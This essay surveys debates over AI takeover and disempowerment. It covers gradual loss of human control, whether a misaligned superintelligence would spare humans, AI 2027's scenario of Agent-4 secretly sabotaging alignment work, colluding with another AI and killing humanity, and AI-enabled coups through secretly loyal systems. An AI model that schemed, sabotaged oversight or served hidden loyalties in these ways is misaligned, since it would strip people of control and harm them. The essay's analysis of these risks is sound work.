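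Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state as an institution, elected officials might approve decisions they had no real part in. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. A critic quoted in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* thinks corrigible AI, which lets people correct its goals, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would help, because people could change course once they saw what was happening. But a firm that used this ability to slow down would still lose customers to a firm that didn't.

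### Owners, advisers and willing delegation

The economic objection is that people would own the AI systems, so if the systems don't earn wages, all their income goes to people. Even if they did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half and distribute the money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests paying everyone a sum from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. People's income would then not depend on a new government decision each year.

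The replies to this objection concern how secure ownership would be. Property rights exist because a state enforces them. Today a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no other income. Kulveit adds that a person can hold legal title without real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it. These are good reasons not to treat ownership as a guarantee, but they don't explain why all owners would lose control. The objection remains strong against the claim that nobody would keep any power, though it offers less comfort to the many people who own very little.

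*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal version of the same defence. AI systems would operate through corporations that people own, and voters could ban those corporations from critical sectors or license them based on their record. This could work for as long as voters can get such laws passed and enforced, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters will keep that power.

Aligned AI could also warn people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all gradually become powerless when each could ask an honest, superintelligent adviser where things were heading. These leaders are few, would deal with each other repeatedly, and could use AI to help them reach agreements.

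Defenders reply that good advice often isn't enough. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little. A leader might also knowingly accept a bargain that gives him wealth and power for a hundred years and leaves everything to his AI afterwards. The critic himself also suggests that people may not want honest advice. In his scenario, roughly twenty leading companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users, and they stop offering blunter models because those make them look bad. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that it would go so far, since AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and the companies' own staff would want accurate answers.

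Other critics say the paper underestimates resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include feedback that increases the danger but none that reduces it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements for and against AI, countries adopting it at different speeds, and perhaps major conflict before the most powerful systems arrive. This is a serious problem for any forecast of a smooth decline. It is less clear that resistance would lead to a better outcome, because conflict can also speed up an arms race. Resistance is also most effective while employers and governments still need people, when the losses are smallest and easiest to ignore.

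Finally, people may hand over decisions because they prefer the results. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, disempowerment has to be permanent, so much depends on whether people can realistically take the decisions back. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has lost nothing important if it could switch back next week. But a country could not easily take back control once nobody there understands its power grid, army or tax system, even if every transfer was voluntary and popular.

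### A loss without a date

British history shows how hard it is to date a gradual loss of power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649. The Bill of Rights limited the crown in 1689, and in 1708 a monarch refused a bill for the last time. Historians can defend any of these dates, or a later one, as the point when monarchs stopped ruling. (A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that kings are a poor precedent for a peaceful loss of power, since so much of theirs went through war and revolution.)

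A gradual loss of control to AI would be at least as hard to date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that it has no single responsible agent or defining event. Researchers do not yet know which thresholds matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may overlook small reductions in control until they have already given up their authority. Duvenaud has pointed to a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing.

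Any such index would involve value judgments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence, but doesn't specify how that influence is distributed, so a score of 0.5 might describe a world where everyone has some say or one where a small group has a great deal. Observers may also be looking for different kinds of loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a distinction between AI systems dominating people, leaving people less able to get what they want, and playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. The third could happen even if people were rich, comfortable and free of the first two.

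Permanence is even harder to observe. In 2060, two people might agree on who makes which decisions but disagree about whether this is disempowerment, because one of them thinks the next election could reverse it. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of gradual disempowerment by 2060 therefore has to say what would count as disempowerment and who would judge it, or nobody could score the forecast.

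Krueger, another of the paper's authors, thinks the process has begun. "We are handing over more and more power to it," he said of AI in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* in September 2026. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and runs Evitable, a non-profit that warns about AI risks. In an essay that January, Krueger (2026) wrote that humanity could be completely disempowered and go extinct, and that this "could be more likely than not" unless the world changes course. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

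People sometimes shorten Krueger's estimate to the claim that losing control is more likely than not, but his wording is more tentative and the outcome he describes is worse. His estimate also covers both a sudden takeover and a gradual loss, with no separate figure for the gradual route. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described very rough notes, gives only a ratio. Its guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Both estimates could be right, because Krueger's includes worlds where alignment fails.

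## Whether machines in charge would keep people alive

People might survive an AI takeover, since machines that held all the power could leave them alone, look after them or keep them for some purpose. Writers have imagined this for decades, usually with humans as pets.

### Pets and zoo animals

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said he could imagine a time when people would be to robots as dogs are to humans. Improve the News' *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?* lists the remark without a date or source, but it appears to come from a 1987 interview in *Omni* magazine. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that if we were lucky the machines might keep us as pets. Minsky later disputed another quotation in the same article, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, so this one may be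 inexact too.

In 2015 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, asked whether people would be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. A few months later he sounded content with people being pets. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) includes a zookeeper scenario, in which an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive and they feel like animals in a zoo. Tegmark offers it as one of about a dozen possible futures and does not predict it.

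These remarks give little reason to expect either survival or extinction. The detailed arguments are mostly in LessWrong posts and comments. Soares and Yudkowsky argue there that people would die, while Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, think survival is a serious possibility.

### What it would cost to spare people

Both sides agree that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, if only as a side effect of using the world's resources. Soares (2023) adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI would also have a reason to kill people, because those who had built one superintelligence might build another that could rival it. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that the AI could prevent this by guarding people instead, since even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy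 compared with the people themselves.

If an AI spared people, it would probably lose mainly time. It would have to expand its industry a little more slowly to keep Earth livable, or to move everyone into shelters first. Because the universe is expanding, each delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Christiano, replying to Soares, guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), similarly thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use.

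The kinds of survival that would take the fewest resources are unattractive. An AI with only a slight reason to spare people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks could use about a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth would take more than either, though he still estimates less than a billionth.

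### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that superintelligences would not spare us even if they had to give up very little to do so. He was answering a claim, popular among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In his example, they surround the Sun with solar collectors, and to spare us they would have to leave a gap for the light that falls on Earth.

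By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion. That share is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would not give it to you just because he can afford to.

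The arithmetic is correct, and so is the narrow point that a low price is not a reason to buy. Even at $77 each, Arnault could buy fewer than three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that. Critics in the comments objected that he has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the poor would have been right. But his spending depends on what he wants, and his wealth alone doesn't tell us that.

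The example still makes the request look more arbitrary than it is. One commenter thinks it would be fairer to ask whether Arnault would pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction, and he probably would. Yudkowsky himself says that if an AI did want to keep us, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

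The calculation also assumes that some AI would use nearly all the Sun's light. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI to persist with hard problems. If one of their systems escaped and ran on a small solar panel in the woods, bothering nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

### Caring a little

In this debate, an AI "cares" about people if it will give up something else to keep them alive. Christiano finds it hard to rule out that an AI would care a little. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and human societies would spend much more than that on things like helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. He thinks an AI's preferences would also form messily, and that it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it in many ways. Another commenter under Soares's post suggests that training on human culture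 might teach an AI to respect the boundaries of existing beings, even without any special fondness for humans.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans. But such an AI might replace us with a version it liked better, much as people who want to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

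A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises a different problem. An AI could place some value on people and still devote nothing to them, because it always had a better use for the resources. In the same way, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference.

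Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means being willing to spend a small share of one's resources, however rich one is. He says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

Much of the disagreement about survival depends on which of these descriptions would fit a superintelligence, and nobody has a good way to find out. Humans sometimes behave as Greenblatt describes, but they are a single example, and evolution shaped them in ways that AI training does not copy. Greenblatt also concedes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing very small aims that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of what they are doing.

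### Why trade does not guarantee a living

People might also survive by being useful to the machines. The usual argument relies on *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

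This shows that both countries gain from the trade, but it doesn't show that the weaker one earns enough to live on. Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work for 10 cents' worth of electricity. No employer will then pay her more than 10 cents a day. If machines have also bid up the price of land and energy until a day's food costs $5, she will starve, even though an employer who hired her for 5 cents would save money. Something like this happened to horses when cars arrived. They could still pull a cart as well as before, but for many of them the work was worth less than their hay cost.

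The principle also leaves out theft. When Europeans reached the Americas, they could often gain more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived on it. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take a person apart and use the material to make a better trading partner.

Another trade argument is that an AI might keep people alive because doing so would take few resources and aliens it met later might trade for them. It might also bargain with civilisations it could never contact by predicting what they would reward, which philosophers call *acausal trade*. Shulman also mentions that an AI might keep people for what it could learn from them.

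Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he says one idea related to acausal trade has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. One of Greenblatt's critics points out that the buyers might not want living people, because a collector might prefer a frozen copy.

The critic asked Greenblatt how much of his hope that an AI would spare people came from trade. Greenblatt said perhaps 60%, with the other 40% coming from AI that cares about people for their own sake, but added that he didn't really know. If that split is right, more than half of the most detailed case for survival depends on buyers, and there is no evidence that they exist.

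### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into something very different, and he counts the outcome as extinction if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

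| How people might die | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| The AI's industry makes Earth unlivable | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changes them beyond recognition | 4% |
| Killing people helps the AI win or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction |

For the first row, he puts the chance that an AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive at 85%. He gives a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or racing other AIs. This gives 0.85 × 0.80, or about a 70% chance that people are spared. He raises this a little because some AIs might care much more or might not want to expand quickly. The three rows together give about a 23% chance of extinction, which he rounds to 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the cases without extinction, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75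 × 0.35, or about one half.

A slight reason to spare people would barely reduce deaths in the last row, because an AI that might lose a war risks losing much more than a month. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover. A few days' lead could win one AI a much larger share of everything, even though it makes no difference to AIs as a group. Greenblatt expects less killing, partly because human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. A critic replies that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not need one.

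Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and he has revised his numbers more than once. Under Soares's post he first gave figures that imply a one in three chance of literal extinction, then lowered his chance that more than 99% of people would die to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%. He also put the chance of something like extinction at 25%, apparently counting only deaths caused by industry. A commenter under the notes shares many of his intuitions but gives no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even slightly, whether for their own sake or for trade.

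These figures make it hard to justify near certainty that everyone would die, but they all rest on too little evidence to show that people would probably survive.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to deliberately make AI care deeply about people. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said in Las Vegas on August 12, 2025 (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*). According to Fortune (2025), he too expects smart AI agents to seek survival and control, and he doesn't think people can keep such systems submissive. A baby's crying affects what its mother does, and this is the only case Hinton knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

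An obvious objection is that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code and remove the caring. Hinton answered this at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said a mother might wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't choose to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good answer for a system that really cares about people, since it would have a reason to go on caring.

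Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI a maternal instinct doesn't explain how to make it care about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method for this, and Futurism's *Mommy Issues* asks whether a maternal instinct exists in humans. Soares agrees that an AI that cared about people and enjoyed having them around wouldn't kill them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one. Hinton seems to know this. At a talk in Toronto, he called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

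If Hinton's proposal worked, people would live but would not be in charge. One of his slides in Toronto said that AI should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Unlike real babies, who grow up and eventually take over from their parents, the humans in his proposal would never take over from the AI.

### Whether survival is enough

Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether people would end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He mainly wants the future of the universe to be wonderful, and in any of these cases people would have lost nearly all of that future. Shulman objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, so he argues that it is misleading to tell them they will almost certainly die when survival is a real possibility. He compares this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions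 target will soon kill everyone. Soares doubts that most people would still have these priorities after careful thought.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay would rather be a happy pet than dead, and notes that many people today depend on others and still have lives worth living. This preference assumes that AI would keep its pets happy. Another commenter worries about outcomes worse than death, which people tend to leave out when they hope that AI will "care a little". A reader of Greenblatt's notes suspects that many religious people would rather die than have an AI turn them into software and trade them to aliens.

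The definition of doom can change a person's p(doom) a lot. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20% and accepts Greenblatt's original estimates. If doom means extinction, her p(doom) is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. If doom also includes survival without power, it is 20%. Her own chance of being killed by an AI takeover is about 10%, if she has no reason to think she is safer than anyone else. If she instead thought that 95% of takeovers would end in extinction, the first two figures would be 19% and 20%, and the definition would hardly matter.

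## A transition that goes well under company control

In another possible future, AI makes most people richer and healthier but obeys only the leaders of one or a few companies. For this to go well, alignment has to work, so that the systems do what those leaders want. The leaders also have to treat everyone else well. And their control has to be shared or limited, or they have to be replaceable, so that other people can do something if the leaders behave badly.

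Limits on leaders' power can partly make up for bad leadership, which is why voters don't need an exceptionally good president if they can remove a bad one, but nothing makes up for failed alignment. If alignment works but nobody can limit or replace the company's leaders, a good result depends on them and their successors staying decent for as long as they hold power.

### The two endings of AI 2027

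*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the best-known story of such a transition. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its AI research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows about two months behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging their work on alignment, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, which also worries that the company is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

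In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and secretly makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned. People live on a luxurious basic income until mid-2030, when the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons to take the land people occupy.

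In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut them down. They return to a weaker design that reasons in readable English and develop it into a superintelligence, Safer-4, by April 2028. Meanwhile the President makes OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Companies and the state therefore share control, but the executives hold about half the seats.

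Readers shouldn't treat the two endings as equally likely forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful route from roughly the same start. They don't recommend this second ending as a plan. They think it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they attribute its success partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles".

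They have also revised their dates. The original pace for 2027 was roughly their median guess, and they thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that they later moved back the arrival of fully autonomous coding, the step that sets off rapid self-improvement in the story. A delay gives more time to decide who should control such systems, but it doesn't change the argument about what happens if people never decide.

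### What people get and what they cannot refuse

By 2030 in the slowdown ending, most people are far better off than they were.

| What ordinary people receive | What comes with it |
|---|---|
| A generous basic income | Little bargaining power, because machines are taking over almost all work |
| A superintelligent adviser on their phones | It avoids honest answers on certain topics |
| Clean, safe cities | A surveillance system that mostly limits itself to real crime |
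| A mostly fair election in 2028 | A committee that controls the AI whoever wins |
| Peace between the United States and China | A world government under obvious American control |

People can ignore the adviser, and some turn to religion or reject consumerism, but they cannot opt out of the surveillance or vote out the committee. During the 2028 campaign, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and the public mostly accepts this.

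That acceptance is hard to interpret. The government releases a version of Safer-4 to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve public opinion of AI. Chinese citizens get democratic elections only after a bloodless coup that the American and Chinese AI systems had been planning for years.

The full committee has to approve any change to the AI's written goals and rules, the committee's formal orders outrank those of any single leader, and each member can read the others' conversations with the AI. These rules make it hard for one member to plot against the rest, but they don't stop the members from acting together against everyone else. The election stays mostly fair because enough members want it to, some from idealism and some because a colleague might expose them.

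Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that this arrangement can't last. People would eventually notice how much power the committee has and demand it back, and the committee would have to either give it up or subvert democracy. They find both plausible. If the members disagreed, the AI would not serve just one side, and Congress could gain real influence. But some members might want to keep power, or fear that a superintelligent investigator working for someone else would uncover their past crimes. The AI could also offer them a nonviolent, almost risk-free way to stay in charge that still looked democratic. The members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, though outsiders might still not know the result in 2030.

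Even in the hopeful ending, only alignment clearly succeeds. Most people live well, but whether they can ever replace their rulers depends on a struggle they can't see.

### Power without helpers

Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this obstacle. They point out in their summary of the paper that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants. If machines did those jobs, people might no longer be able to stop a coup by refusing to take part.

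Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and describe three dangers. An institution's leader could replace its staff with AI loyal only to him. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. Unlike the gradual loss of power, a coup needs somebody to plan it, and they think the people most likely to attempt one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

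*AI 2027* describes how a leader could turn open authority into secret control. In its example, an AI's written rules require it to follow the chief executive's orders, and she orders it to make the next generation of AIs secretly loyal to her. Those AIs build successors with the same loyalty. Once these systems run the company, the ministries and the army's drones, she can seize power whenever she likes. Her original order would probably be legal, so training the first AI to obey the law would not stop her.

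In the slowdown ending, a few people in OpenBrain's new leadership fantasise about such a plan, but nobody tries it. Some aren't ruthless enough, and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Researchers can also read the AI's reasoning, which would expose a hidden loyalty as well as a hidden goal. But that protection weakens as the systems improve. People can't follow Safer-3's reasoning directly, so they rely on its predecessor to check it. AI systems produce most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe.

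The coup this warning describes is avoidable. If developers can make AI loyal to a person, they can probably make it loyal to the law. They could train military systems to refuse to help with a coup and to stay out of constitutional disputes. They could also let many people use the same capabilities and watch how others use them. A company that attempted a coup would face rivals with similar AI, unless it had a large lead. But the people best placed to carry out a coup may not agree to the safeguards in time.

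### What Amodei hopes for and what he fears

People can be hopeful about powerful AI without thinking that companies should rule. Amodei made the hopeful case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), Amodei suggests that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, much as life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. He also thought the economy might grow by 10–20% a year for a sustained period. At those rates it would double in about four to seven years, whereas the world economy now takes around twenty.

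With growth like that, even a small share of the gains could make most people richer than they are today. This is the best reason to think people might do well under companies they can't control. But Amodei doesn't expect the gains to spread on their own. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he predicted severe disruption to jobs and called for higher taxes on the rich. John D. Rockefeller's fortune once equalled about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI producing personal fortunes in the trillions. Once ordinary citizens had lost their economic leverage, people that rich might control government policy through their influence, without a coup.

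In the essay, Amodei also ranks those who might misuse AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party first, then democratic governments with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. The companies have data centres, expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. But he argues that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so many steps toward tyranny would be illegal for them or look very suspicious.

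He still thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

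These admissions deserve some weight, since the head of an AI company has little to gain by making them. I would give his ranking less weight, because he has an interest in it. A threat from China is also an argument for letting American companies stay ahead. The ranking also depends on companies lacking the tools of a state. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain quickly gains such tools, because the AI that pilots the army's robots runs in its data centres.

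The companies justify going on partly by arguing that somebody worse would otherwise win. According to Smith, people at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that if they don't build superintelligence, Musk or the Chinese Communist Party will, and that it will obey whoever builds it. This argument depends on who would behave well, and every company can claim that it would, but outsiders can't check. Amodei says he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That is a costly sign of good intentions, but it would not change who gives Anthropic's AI its instructions.

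### What binds the companies now

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual structures that are meant to put a public mission above profit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its board. So at either company, people who don't profit from it could in principle have the chief executive replaced.

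Each arrangement has weaknesses. When OpenAI restructured, the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The public does not choose the foundation's directors or the trustees.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest. If AI did most of a company's work, staff would no longer have this power, either to protect a leader or to resist one. The outcome of a dispute between a board and a chief executive might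 then depend on which of them the AI obeyed.

The newest constraint is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight:

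- technical controls on the models during training and use, including checks that they don't hack other systems
- an internal team that tests whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

This could help with alignment, and a good auditor might also find a secret loyalty. But none of the four layers limits whose orders the AI may follow. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, and its highest authority in each company is part of that company's own board. In early October 2026 the accord was about a week old, so nobody could judge how well the companies would keep to it.

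The AI Futures Project has proposed going much further. In July it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Spreading power would make it harder for one group to dominate the rest, but more groups could lose control of their own systems, so the proposal depends on using the delay to make progress on alignment.

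### An outcome that surveys leave out

None of the well-known expert surveys seems to include a question about how likely it is that AI will obey a few company leaders and that people will do well under them. Researchers have said how much they worry about concentrated power, but that doesn't show how likely they think it is. Experts answering the usual question about doom would mostly count rule by a few executives as "not doom", since some humans would still be in charge.

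Suppose a survey asks two researchers for the chance of doom, and both answer 10%. The first also thinks there is a 20% chance that company leaders will gain permanent control of aligned AI, and that they are as likely to use it well as badly. The second thinks company control is impossible. The first researcher's 90% for "not doom" therefore includes 10 percentage points for kind rulers and 10 for cruel ones. If the survey had asked whether most people would permanently lose their say in the future, she would have answered 30% and he would still have answered 10%.

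## The argument that AI will remain an ordinary technology

Some researchers expect AI to change the world at about the same pace as electricity or the internet did, which would leave governments, firms and voters time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both are computer scientists at Princeton, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts because these tend to treat AI as if it were another species.

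### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that people often group together as "AI progress". Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. Finally, people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Each step has its own pace, and adoption is usually the slowest.

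Electricity did not make factories much more productive until about forty years after Edison's first power station. Owners gained little by just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the buildings, gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators want evidence from real patients, which takes time to collect however capable the software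 is.

For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on exam results. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because nobody had to rebuild a factory to start using a chatbot. A doctor can consult one on her phone without waiting for her hospital to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that wide use can still be shallow. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That was a fair answer in 2025, but a survey of early use doesn't show how quickly use can deepen.

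### Why intelligence may not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They prefer to focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically almost the same as people thousands of years ago but have far more power because of knowledge, tools and institutions. They see AI as another such tool, which can also make people more powerful.

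They also think AI has little room to outdo skilled people at many tasks, because the results depend on chance or on information nobody has. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction might still hold if read strictly, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests. But the result suggests that skilled humans are further from the limit of persuasion than the essay implied.

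Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary commercial pressure to help keep AI under control. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible, and the robot ran red lights or stole the paperclips, the company would withdraw it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This pressure works well against failures that show up early, but less well against the failure Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise.

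### Resilience instead of prevention

If catastrophe is unlikely to come from one sudden leap, it makes sense to prepare society for many smaller shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *resilience* and prefer it to *nonproliferation*, which means restricting who can build or obtain powerful models. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put the defences in email filters and browsers. They also worry that nonproliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure could affect everybody.

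Most resilience measures would be useful even if AI did not remain an ordinary technology. Better computer security, for example, helps against criminals, hostile states and runaway AI agents. But resilience means recovering from harm, which is impossible after extinction. Someone who puts even a small probability on a sudden takeover therefore has a reason to want prevention as well.

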